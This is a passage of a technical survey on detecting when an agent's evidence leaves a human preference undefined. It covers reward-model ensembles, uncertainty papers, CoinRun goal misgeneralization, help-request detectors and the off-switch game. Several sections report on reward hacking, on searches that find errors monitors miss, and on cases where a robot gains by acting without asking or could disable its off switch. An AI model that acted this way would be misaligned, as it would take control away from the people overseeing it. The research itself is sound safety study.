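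Researchers have tried to relax this. "Agnostic" KWIK handles some cases in which no hypothesis is exactly right, but Taylor and colleagues warn that the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear hypotheses. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) describes a version that allows up to k mistakes. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) assigns a penalty to both mistakes and abstentions, and KWIK corresponds to an infinite penalty for mistakes. The paper drops realizability and seeks guarantees on regret, which is how much worse the learner does than the best rule available to it. Such a guarantee does not protect the vase if every available rule assigns the wrong value to vases.

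KWIK also assumes that every input has a true answer. If a dilemma splits people evenly, the true answer is 0.5, and the learner will confidently predict 0.5 after enough labels.

### A Bayesian version

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability instead of keeping or discarding it. In the tank example, it could have a variable for how much light levels matter. It would then be uncertain about any image whose label depends on that variable. Taylor and colleagues caution that choosing the right variables is difficult in practice.

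Detection also depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose a designer thinks texture is unlikely to matter and gives "count smooth" a probability of 0.01, leaving the other two rewards to share the rest. The red, furred cube now has a mean reward of 0.99 and a standard deviation of only 0.10, which a detector might ignore. More training data of the same kind wouldn't change this. All three rewards predict every rube and blegg perfectly, so their relative probabilities stay where the designer set them.

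MIRI's proposal starts from the assumption that the agent's initial probabilities, Q, are wrong. Some unknown distribution P is the right one. The agent can still do well if Q contains a "grain of truth", meaning that for every hypothesis f

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

for some constant k. A hypothesis that deserves a probability of 0.5 must then get at least 0.05 if k is 10. The condition is useful because it limits how badly the agent can misjudge a risk. Let L(f) be the loss, never negative, from following a given policy if f is true. Multiplying both sides by L(f) and adding up over all hypotheses shows that the expected loss under P is at most k times the expected loss under Q. If the agent chooses a policy whose probability of disaster is 1 in 1,000 by its own estimate, the correct probability is at most 1 in 100.

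This condition is weaker than requiring the agent to have the right probabilities, but if Q gives the owner's real preference a probability of zero and P doesn't, no value of k satisfies it. MIRI described the work as unfinished, with early results suggesting that an agent could avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings.

### Building the set in practice

Nobody can list the plausible reward functions for a language model by hand, so developers usually train an ensemble, a group of reward models with different random starting points, on the same comparisons. Sometimes each member also gets a different random sample of the data. The standard deviation of the members' scores measures their disagreement. To save computing power, developers often share one large pretrained network among the members and train a small separate output network, or "head", for each. Dropout uses less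 computing power by repeating the prediction on a single network with different parts randomly switched off.

An early test favoured separate heads over dropout. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues trained agents to walk from the left half of a small grid to a target in the right half, then swapped the two halves. A network with ten heads, each trained on a random selection of the data, gave higher uncertainty in the swapped grid than in the original throughout training, while a network with dropout sometimes gave higher uncertainty in the original. Adding a fixed random network to each head, which makes the heads differ more where there are no data, widened the gap between the two grids. The test covered one simple environment and measured uncertainty about the value of actions in a task with a known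 reward.

A Bayesian output layer covers infinitely many rivals at once. The network turns each answer into a list of features z, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training gives a probability distribution over the weights, from which the uncertainty about an answer's reward follows:

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

In a common simplified version, H is the sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over all training comparisons, plus a constant λ on each diagonal entry. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers. The formula resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but H is built from the differences between answers within each comparison, so it reflects what the model could have learned from the comparisons.

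Suppose the features are redness and smoothness, and in each of 100 comparisons the preferred object had one more unit of both. With λ = 1, H has 101 on the diagonal and 100 elsewhere. For an object with features (1, 1), u is √(2/201), or about 0.10. For (1, −1), which is red but furred, u is √2, or about 1.41. As with the correlated features earlier, the data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. But u only reflects uncertainty about features that the network computes. If the network doesn't represent texture, a furred cube and a smooth one have the same z and the same small uncertainty.

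Ensembles can fail in the same way. If colour is the easiest feature to learn, all ten members may learn "count red", even from different random starting points. Developers can encourage the members to find different explanations by training them to agree on the labelled examples and disagree on unlabelled ones, as the ACE method does. In the sorting task, they could collect unlabelled photographs that include red, furred cubes. They would then train two members to score ordinary rubes and bleggs correctly, with a bonus for scoring the other objects differently. One might learn colour and the other texture. The unlabelled photographs have to contain the unusual combinations, but nobody has to know what those objects are worth. Inverse reward design builds its set of rival reward functions differently, by treating the reward that a designer wrote down as evidence about what the designer wanted.

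### Comparing an agent's values with its own predictions

Some agents can form an ensemble from components they already have. They learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a state, and a model of the world, which predicts the next state and reward. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes et al., 2022) combines the two into several estimates of a state's value. The first comes directly from the value function. The others use the model to predict k steps ahead, for different values of k, then add the predicted rewards to the value function's estimate for the last predicted state, discounting later rewards as usual.

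In a familiar state, these estimates should agree. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the value function gives a state 10 points. If the model predicts a reward of 1 and a next state also worth 10, the second estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. In an unfamiliar state, the value function might still give 10, while the model predicts no reward and a next state worth 5, for an estimate of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Two steps ahead, the model might predict no reward and a state worth 2, for an estimate of 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. The standard deviation of these three estimates is about 3.5.

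Filos and colleagues trained agents on varying numbers of levels from five video games. The estimates agreed closely on training levels and less closely on new ones, and training on more levels reduced the disagreement on new ones. In a small grid, a policy that avoided states with high disagreement was more robust when the researchers made the effects of actions more random. The agent can measure this disagreement without extra networks, and it can check a plan before carrying it out.

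The method can miss an undefined preference because the value function and the model learn from the same rewards. If the agent's reward is "count red", both can learn to count red objects and agree about a red, furred cube. The experiments test whether an agent has learned to predict its reward. They don't test for undefined preferences, because the games' designers had defined rewards for every level.

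### How well reward models know their own uncertainty

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty: an ensemble of heads, an ensemble that adjusts every layer of the network slightly differently for each member, dropout, and a Bayesian output layer. The researchers trained the reward models on three sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The underlying language models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but the two most computationally demanding methods used models with at most 4 billion.

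Each method gives an answer a reward and an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones:

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, 500 of them confidently, and 200 wrong, 40 of them confidently. Its score is 500/840 − 40/360, or about 0.48. A model that was never confident would score 0.

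The Bayesian layer was best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. Both methods take their features from a frozen network, and they did much better when that network was already a reward model than when it was a general language model. Most earlier studies used general models, so their results may understate how well these methods can perform. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

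The paper also stresses that members of an ensemble can drift to different zero points during training, as in the example of 3 and 103, which inflates their standard deviation. A small penalty that keeps each member's average reward near zero prevents this. The intervals can also overstate uncertainty about a preference. Suppose two answers share one uncertain feature and are otherwise identical, and each has a reward of 2 ± 1. Their intervals overlap completely, and the implied probability of preferring one to the other ranges from 0.12 to 0.88. Yet the uncertain feature contributes equally to both rewards, so every rival function would give both answers the same reward.

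RewardBench differs from the training data, so the test involves some distribution shift, but the main results don't show how the estimates change as answers differ more from that data. The researchers also deliberately left out reinforcement learning, which can produce answers unlike any in the comparisons.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to use uncertainty during reinforcement learning. Their method, UARM, trains a single network on numerical ratings to predict several quantiles of the rating an answer might get, such as the values that 10, 50 and 90 per cent of ratings would fall below. It then uses held-out ratings to choose how much of the predicted range an interval must span to contain at least 90 per cent of true ratings, which is a form of conformal prediction.

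The tests used three datasets of ratings for helpfulness, overall quality and the severity of harm. Each method selected the half of the test answers for which its predictions were most certain. The table shows the share of the variation in ratings (R²) that each method's predictions explained on that half.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
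| Ordinary ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best competing method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM came first on all three datasets, though its lead over the best competitor was small. Each method makes its own predictions and also selects its own half of them, so a higher figure could come from better predictions rather than a better way of picking out the reliable ones.

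During reinforcement learning, UARM gives less weight to uncertain rewards. The training method it modifies compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. In one illustration, a padded answer wrongly gets 20 points and a good one gets 8, while the average is 9. Ordinary training would strongly encourage the padded answer and discourage the good one. UARM multiplies each answer's influence by S/(S + N), where S is the estimated variance in rewards due to real differences in quality and N is the uncertainty about that answer's reward, also expressed as a variance. If S is 4, an answer with N = 1 keeps 80 per cent of its influence and one with N = 36 keeps 10 per cent.

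Pan and colleagues claim that this reduces reward hacking, but their main experiments measure only predictions on fixed datasets, and they leave broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work. They also acknowledge that severe distribution shift could make the intervals unreliable. The 90 per cent guarantee requires new answers to resemble the held-out ones, and a language model that exploits a flaw in its reward model produces answers unlike them.

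### Turning disagreement into a lower reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules for combining an ensemble's rewards are versions of one formula:

effective reward = −β × ln(average of exp(−r/β))

The average is over the members' rewards r, and a smaller β makes the formula more cautious. The result approaches the ordinary mean as β grows, and the lowest reward that any member assigns as β approaches 0. The red, furred cube, with rewards of 1, 0 and 1, gets 0.66 at β = 10, 0.55 at β = 1 and 0.11 at β = 0.1.

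If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula simplifies to μ − σ²/(2β). Developers already use rules like this, which subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. For the cube at β = 1, the simplified formula gives 0.56, close to the exact value. At β = 0.1 it gives −0.44, which is too cautious because it is lower than any of the three rewards.

The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but its analysis shows that small ensembles estimate variance poorly. With five members and normally distributed rewards, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71 per cent of the variance itself. Reducing that error to 10 per cent would take about 200 members, and more members don't help if they all make the same mistake. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier findings that members of an ensemble can fail in the same way, and that taking the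 lowest reward can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar. They argue that caution should increase where reinforcement learning leads to unfamiliar answers, but the formula increases it only if the members disagree about those answers.

### Missing evidence or divided annotators

Rival models can disagree because they lack evidence, and people can disagree however much evidence there is. An ensemble that predicts probabilities can partly separate the two. Let pₖ be the probability that member k gives to a rater preferring answer A to answer B, and let p be the average over all members. The variance of the rater's answer, counted as 1 for A and 0 for B, is p(1 − p), and it splits exactly into two parts:

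p(1 − p) = average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) + variance of pₖ

The first part is the unpredictability that each member attributes to the raters, and the second is the disagreement between members.

| Predictions of two members | Average | Unpredictable raters | Disagreement between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

Both ensembles predict 0.5 on average. In the first row, every member predicts that raters will choose A half the time. In the second, some members give A a probability near 1 and others near 0, so asking a few raters would show which are right.

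To find out why the raters are unpredictable, developers still have to look at their individual answers. Disagreement among the ensemble's members can be misleadingly small if they are all wrong in the same way. It also shrinks as evidence accumulates, so an ensemble, like a novelty detector, will not flag a familiar dilemma on which raters always split. Comparing rival reward functions therefore helps to find where evidence is missing, but it does little to identify people who have no settled preference or who disagree with each other.

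The three papers from 2026 handle this distinction differently. *RewardUQ* aims to measure uncertainty from missing evidence, while the Bradley-Terry formula accounts separately for variation in raters' choices. UARM's intervals combine both sources of uncertainty. They can be wide because similar answers received very different ratings, and Pan and colleagues also expect them to widen where data are sparse. But a single network trained only on red, smooth cubes rated 1 may predict a narrow interval around 1 for a furred cube.

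Hahami and colleagues want the variance to reflect missing evidence, but their formula accepts any distribution of rewards. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of annotators would score an answer at 3 and the rest would score it at −5. At β = 1, the answer's effective reward is about −3.8, far below its mean of 0.6. The result is the same if seven out of ten reward models score the answer at 3 and the other three score it at −5. A low reward is a sensible precaution when models disagree, until more data show which of them are right, but when annotators disagree it comes close to giving the minority a veto. That may be fair when the minority faces serious harm, but the designer would be deciding whose preferences count through a setting meant for statistical uncertainty.

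### Gaps and contradictions in written rules

Developers also train language models on written specifications of how a model should behave. These documents can leave a case open or contain conflicting instructions. For example, a specification might require a model to respect users' choices and to protect their health, without explaining what to do when a healthy adult asks for help planning a ten-day fast.

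Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases by comparing models. They generated scenarios in which a model has to choose between two legitimate principles that it can't satisfy together. They gave these to twelve language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, classified the values each response favoured, and measured how far the models diverged. They generated more than 300,000 queries and found over 70,000 cases of significant divergence, as well as thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities in the specifications.

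The twelve models take the place of the rival reward functions. Reward functions in an ensemble are learned from the same evidence, so their disagreement shows what that evidence leaves open. The twelve models, however, come from companies with different specifications, training data and priorities. Two models may respond differently to the request for a fasting plan because each follows a clear rule that the other company doesn't have. Their disagreement is therefore useful for selecting cases for someone to check against the text. Comparing several models trained on the same specification would give more direct evidence of ambiguity in that document.

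Agreement between the reward functions is weak evidence that the specification is unambiguous. Language models learn from much of the same public text, so they may all fill a gap in the specification with the same assumption, which its writers might not share.

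## Checking a detector before relying on it

Developers need to test a detector on situations where the agent's evidence doesn't determine the preference, because familiar data can't show how many ambiguous situations the detector misses.

### What a fair test needs

The tester needs situations where they know what people want but the agent's evidence doesn't settle it. They can create these by withholding evidence. If the owner of the sorting machine wants cubes, a tester could train the machine only on red cubes and blue eggs, then show it blue cubes and red eggs. The test should also include ordinary objects and harmless novelties, such as a red cube on a new conveyor belt, because otherwise a detector that flags everything would get a perfect score.

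Developers should choose the threshold before they see any test results. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, do this without access to the new situations or to the expert who will help the agent. They train a deliberately weak agent on a small part of the training tasks, use the fully trained agent as its expert, and pick the threshold that works best for this pair. To make the weak agent a realistic stand-in, they need to know roughly how badly the fully trained agent will perform in the new situations.

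The test should measure how well the detector works, such as by the share of ambiguous situations it flags and the share of other situations it flags by mistake. It should also measure how well the agent does when it acts on the flags, with a deduction for any help it receives. For each step that the expert controls, Danesh and colleagues subtract a penalty of α times the average reward per action. If that average is 0.1 points and α is 0.5, a run that earns 10 points with 40 steps of expert control scores 10 − 40 × 0.05 = 8. They repeat the calculation for several values of α because saving an expert's time matters more to some users than to others.

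The result means little unless it is compared with asking the expert at random. Suppose an agent completes 60 per cent of its tasks alone and an expert completes 95 per cent. Handing a random fifth of the tasks to the expert raises the success rate to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 67 per cent. A detector that also hands over a fifth of the tasks is useful only if it raises the success rate above 67 per cent.

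### False alarms when ambiguity is rare

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of ambiguous states and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. If 1 state in 1,000 is ambiguous, the detector flags about 51 states in 1,000, and fewer than 2 per cent of its flags are correct. The table shows how these figures change as ambiguous states become more common.

| Ambiguous states per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
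|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 49.95 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

The last row describes a test set in which half the states are ambiguous. Such sets are convenient for comparing detectors, but they can make a detector look far more practical than it is. If an agent meets 10,000 states a day and 10 of them are ambiguous, it would raise about 509 alarms, of which only 9 or 10 would be real. The person who checks the alarms may well start dismissing them unread.

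Even if the detector caught every ambiguous state, nearly all its flags would still be false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent would make about half of the flags correct.

False alarms also add up when a detector checks every step of a task. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and 100 independent steps, 63 per cent of tasks would contain at least one false alarm. The real figure will usually be lower because neighbouring steps tend to be similar. Developers should still measure the false-alarm rate per task as well as per step.

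### The agent that runs past the coin

Much of the experimental work on this problem uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. According to Plaut, an agent trained this way ends up collecting the coin about 95 per cent of the time. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

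CoinRun meets the first condition of a fair test. The testers know the coin is the goal, but the training rewards fit "get the coin" and "go right" equally well. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's two parts, an "actor" that chose actions and a "critic" that estimated future reward. They ran the critic on 950 images from different points in the levels. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimates were highest when the character stood at the wall, but the actor moved the character straight through the wall in all 114 trials. The two parts had learned different goals, and neither was the coin. A detector based on the critic's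 estimates would have been unlikely to detect that the coin had moved.

More varied training largely fixes this failure. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original finding and reported that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could handle coins placed elsewhere in it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that automatic methods for selecting training environments can also reduce goal misgeneralization. All these remedies depend on training levels in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. Detectors are meant for the ambiguities that such training has missed.

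### Asking for help in CoinRun

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detectors could identify when a CoinRun agent should ask for help. The researchers trained the agent with the coin at the right-hand end of each level, and an "expert" with the coin in random places. At each step of a test level, a detector determined whether the agent or the expert would act. The researchers ran every detector at many thresholds on 1,000 levels and compared the scores of detectors that asked for help equally often.

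Five of the detectors measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action. One, for example, triggered a request for help when the most probable action had a low probability. All five improved on the agent's unaided score by about the same amount. But most requests came after the character had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. The detectors rarely triggered a request when the character met the coin in the middle of the level, which was the actual difference from training.

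Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, which flags inputs that lie far from the training data. It barely beat the first five detectors when it used the raw image, and did better when it used the agent's internal features. Even with those features, it only matched a rule that had the agent ask for help with a fixed probability at each step, regardless of what was happening in the game.

To find out how much better a detector could do, they trained two more rules directly on the test levels, which developers normally can't do. Both rules far outperformed all the detectors. The rule that used the raw image triggered requests for help in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and in none when it was absent. The rule that used only the agent's internal features triggered them in 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent, mostly near ledges, where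 the coin often lay.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. This is plausible because the agent never needed to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, and it fits what Langosco and colleagues found in the critic. However, the experiment shows only that the second rule didn't use the coin's position. Training a separate network to locate the coin from the agent's features would test their conclusion more directly.

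Plaut reports a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which was still under submission when he described it. There, the expert keeps control for the rest of the level after the agent's first request. The best methods were a threshold on the probability of the agent's most likely action and the rule that asks at random at each step. Ensembles and SVDD did no better than giving the expert control of a random share of levels from the start. Plaut suggests that these detectors struggle because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the changes researchers usually study.

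The random-per-step rule succeeds because it brings help mainly to levels that are going badly, which last longer and so give the agent more chances to ask. If the agent asks with a probability of 1 per cent at each step, it will ask in 39 per cent of levels that it finishes in 50 steps. If it misses the coin and jumps against the wall for 1,000 steps, it will almost certainly ask. The rule does this without examining anything on the screen.

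As Plaut points out, this works only because going to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the wall killed the character after 50 steps, an agent using the same rule would fail to ask in time in 61 per cent of levels. He suggests changing the game so that pursuing the wrong goal is fatal. A detector would then have to detect the ambiguity before the agent acted.

Some detectors ranked differently in the two studies. The probability threshold did clearly worse than random-per-step asking in the 2024 study but was among the best methods in the 2026 study, while SVDD looked better in 2024 than in 2026. In the 2024 study, the agent could regain control after receiving help, which may explain some of the difference. Developers therefore can't assume a detector will keep its ranking when they change what happens after an alarm.

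A broader comparison by Danesh and colleagues also found no reliable winner among 23 methods tested in 19 environments, including video games, grid puzzles and simulated robot tasks. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Confidence scores based on the agent's action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

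The researchers also replaced parts of each method to find what limited its performance. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test brought little improvement in most environments, though CoinRun was an exception. Replacing the simple threshold rules with neural networks trained on the test tasks brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. The best of those networks usually took the agent's raw observations as input, which suggests that an agent trained only to perform a task may not develop features that show when it needs help. However, their CoinRun example changes the difficulty of the levels, so these results are mainly evidence about agents that lack skill, not agents with the wrong goal.

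### Aligned AI's claim to have solved CoinRun

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) claims to have solved the problem with ACE, an algorithm from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, that looks for different explanations of the same training rewards. The researchers used 50,000 levels to measure how often each agent collected a randomly placed coin.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
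|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of two candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a human chose between the two | 71.70% |

The standard agent scored 3.63 percentage points more than an agent that only moved right, and may have done so just by avoiding enemies and obstacles. ACE's best score was 16.20 points above the same baseline. In one level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

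ACE received information that the standard agent didn't have. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and stored images from the first 50 steps of each. It used these images and the training data to produce two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to going right and the other to getting the coin. A human could then look at one high-scoring image for each function and choose the correct function. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

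The experiment is good evidence that a system can recover the intended goal from unlabelled examples and a single human choice. "Solved" is a strong word for an agent that still misses the coin in 28 per cent of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report the score of an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, so it is unclear how many of those misses come from a lack of skill. ACE also didn't have to detect that anything had changed, because the researchers supplied the levels in which the two goals required different behaviour.

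Fortune (2023) reported that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many examples, and that the company wanted ACE to find the right goal the first time it was given unfamiliar data. Doing so would be much closer to what a deployed agent needs. ACE is proprietary, and no independent group appears to have reproduced the CoinRun result.

### Detecting a problem in time

A detector can recognize unfamiliar situations but flag them too late to prevent harm. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Can you trust your Agent?*, using a simulated robot arm that had learned to pick up a box and move it to a target. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 runs under normal conditions. The researchers then made the box larger or heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the edge of the table, or made it move. They recorded a safety failure whenever the robot dropped the object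 on the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres. Runs with a failure rose from 0 in 100 to between 12 and 68 in 100, depending on the change.

They compared three detectors. One measured the distance to the nearest training state, one checked predictions over several steps, and one checked predictions of the next state. All three distinguished changed environments from normal ones almost equally well by the usual measure, the AUC, averaging about 0.90.

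To test whether the alarms came in time, Haider and colleagues set each threshold at the 99th percentile of scores under normal conditions. They then replayed every run that ended in a failure, stopping the robot one step earlier each time until the failure no longer happened. This gave the latest step at which an alarm could have helped, and any later alarm counted as a miss. On average, that step came between 10 and 20 steps before the failure, depending on the change.

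| Detector | Average AUC | Failures detected in time | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training state | 0.90 | 52% | 85% |
| Predictions over several steps | 0.89 | 55% | 84% |
| Predictions of the next state | 0.90 | 65% | 81% |

The averages combine very different results for different types of failure. The nearest-state detector caught 92 per cent of failures in time when the box started near the table's edge, but only 10 per cent when the box was too heavy. A heavy box looks normal until the robot tries to lift it. The next-state detector, which checks how objects respond to the robot's actions, caught 43 per cent of the heavy-box failures.

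Both rates in the table are stricter measures than they first appear. The detection rates seem to count failures that stopping the robot could not have prevented. With the moving box, only 27 of 68 failures were preventable, so a perfect detector would have scored 40 per cent. The false-alarm rates count an alarm as false if no failure followed, though in many of these cases the detector had correctly identified that the box was different.

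If this robot froze at every alarm, it would therefore avoid many drops but also abandon many runs that would have ended safely. Haider and colleagues conclude that such detectors are sensitive but not specific, and that a safety assessment has to include the fallback behaviour. Their experiment covers one simulated task, and the robot's goal was well defined throughout. The results show how hard it is to predict harm in time, but not whether the detectors can recognize an undefined preference.

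### Why optimization makes detection harder

In the earlier example of an agent searching for high rewards, 1 state in 1,000 was mistakenly given a higher reward than any good state. If a detector catches 95 per cent of these errors, 1 state in 20,000 still has a mistakenly high reward and no flag. An agent that picks the highest-scoring unflagged state will choose one of these missed errors whenever its search includes one.

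| States searched | Chance of choosing an undetected error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

In this example, the detector lets the agent search 20 times as many states before reaching the same risk. It doesn't remove the risk, because the search favours the errors that the detector misses.

Ensembles of reward models have a similar weakness. Suppose each model's score for an answer is the sum of three parts: the answer's true quality, an error that all the models share, and an error specific to that model. Across possible answers, let each part follow an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A language model writes 10,000 answers and picks the one with the highest average score from k reward models. The expected quality of the chosen answer is then

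3.85 / √(2 + 1/k)

where 3.85 is the expected maximum of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Reward models | True quality of the chosen answer | Amount by which its score is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 2.60 | 3.12 |
| Unlimited | 2.72 | 2.72 |

If the scores contained no errors, the chosen answer would have a quality of 3.85. Adding reward models removes the errors specific to each one but not the error they share. Because the shared error raises all their scores equally, the models disagree no more about the chosen answer than about a random one. A detector that measures disagreement would therefore not flag an answer whose score is more than 3 points too high.

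Reward models may disagree more about answers unlike their training data. If they do, penalizing disagreement could steer the search away from some errors, but not from errors on which the models agree. The experiments that Hahami and colleagues cite show that real ensembles make such shared errors.

An older experiment with ensembles of agents, rather than reward models, shows why testers should measure detection and outcomes separately. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), agents that used an ensemble to choose actions did not cause significantly fewer catastrophes or solve significantly more levels than a single agent. But after the agents had trained on 10 levels, disagreement among five value functions helped predict when the agent should request an intervention.

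Recent work on reward models leaves much of this question open, since neither *RewardUQ* nor the main experiments on UARM included reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues got encouraging results in reinforcement learning, but their detector isn't an ensemble.

Developers can test a detector under this kind of pressure by varying how hard the agent searches. For each prompt, they could generate 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 answers, discard those the detector flags, and select the remaining answer with the highest reward. People who haven't seen the scores would then judge the selected answers. If the rewards keep rising while the human judgements stop improving or get worse, the search is finding errors the detector misses. Reinforcement learning can find answers that repeated sampling would almost never produce, so developers would need to repeat the test on answers collected during training.

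## Asking a human

When a detector flags a state, the agent can ask a person what to do. This suits case 1, in which the person has a preference but the agent lacks evidence of it. The coffee robot's owner, for example, can say whether she minds a broken vase. Asking helps less in case 2, in which the person finds the options incomparable. If she has to choose, she will usually name one, and the agent may then record a preference she doesn't have.

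### When asking pays

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the decision to ask as a game between a robot and a human. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximize the human's utility, but it doesn't know how much utility the action would bring her. Switching off has a utility of 0.

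Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A human who always judges correctly allows the action only when it is worth +10, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Deferring is better by 6 because she prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 20.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse for a robot than acting or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to a standard theorem of decision theory that free information never has negative expected value.

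If the human errs at rate e, she wrongly stops some good actions and wrongly allows some bad ones. Deferring then yields 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e, which falls below 1 once e passes 6/13, or about 46 per cent. Even a high error rate is therefore tolerable here, but the limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident. The table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −20 and varies the probability that the action is good.

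| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing from deferring to a human, and any human error makes deferring worse than acting. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is certain and wrong would also see no reason to defer.

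The model also requires the human's decision to depend on whether the action is good. If she approved proposals at random with probability p, deferring would yield p × 1, which is never more than acting at once would yield. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann rule to represent a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 0.1, she wrongly stops the +10 action 27 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the −20 action only 12 per cent of the time, so deferring yields about 4.4.

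Developers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more inclined to defer also reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. In addition, the human's decision is the only source of information about her utility in their model. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

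### A human who sees only part of the situation

The human in the off-switch game knows everything that matters about the proposal. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI assistant has some code that would delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

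| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can base her decision only on her version. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is 2, so the overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is true even though the person is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the assistant.

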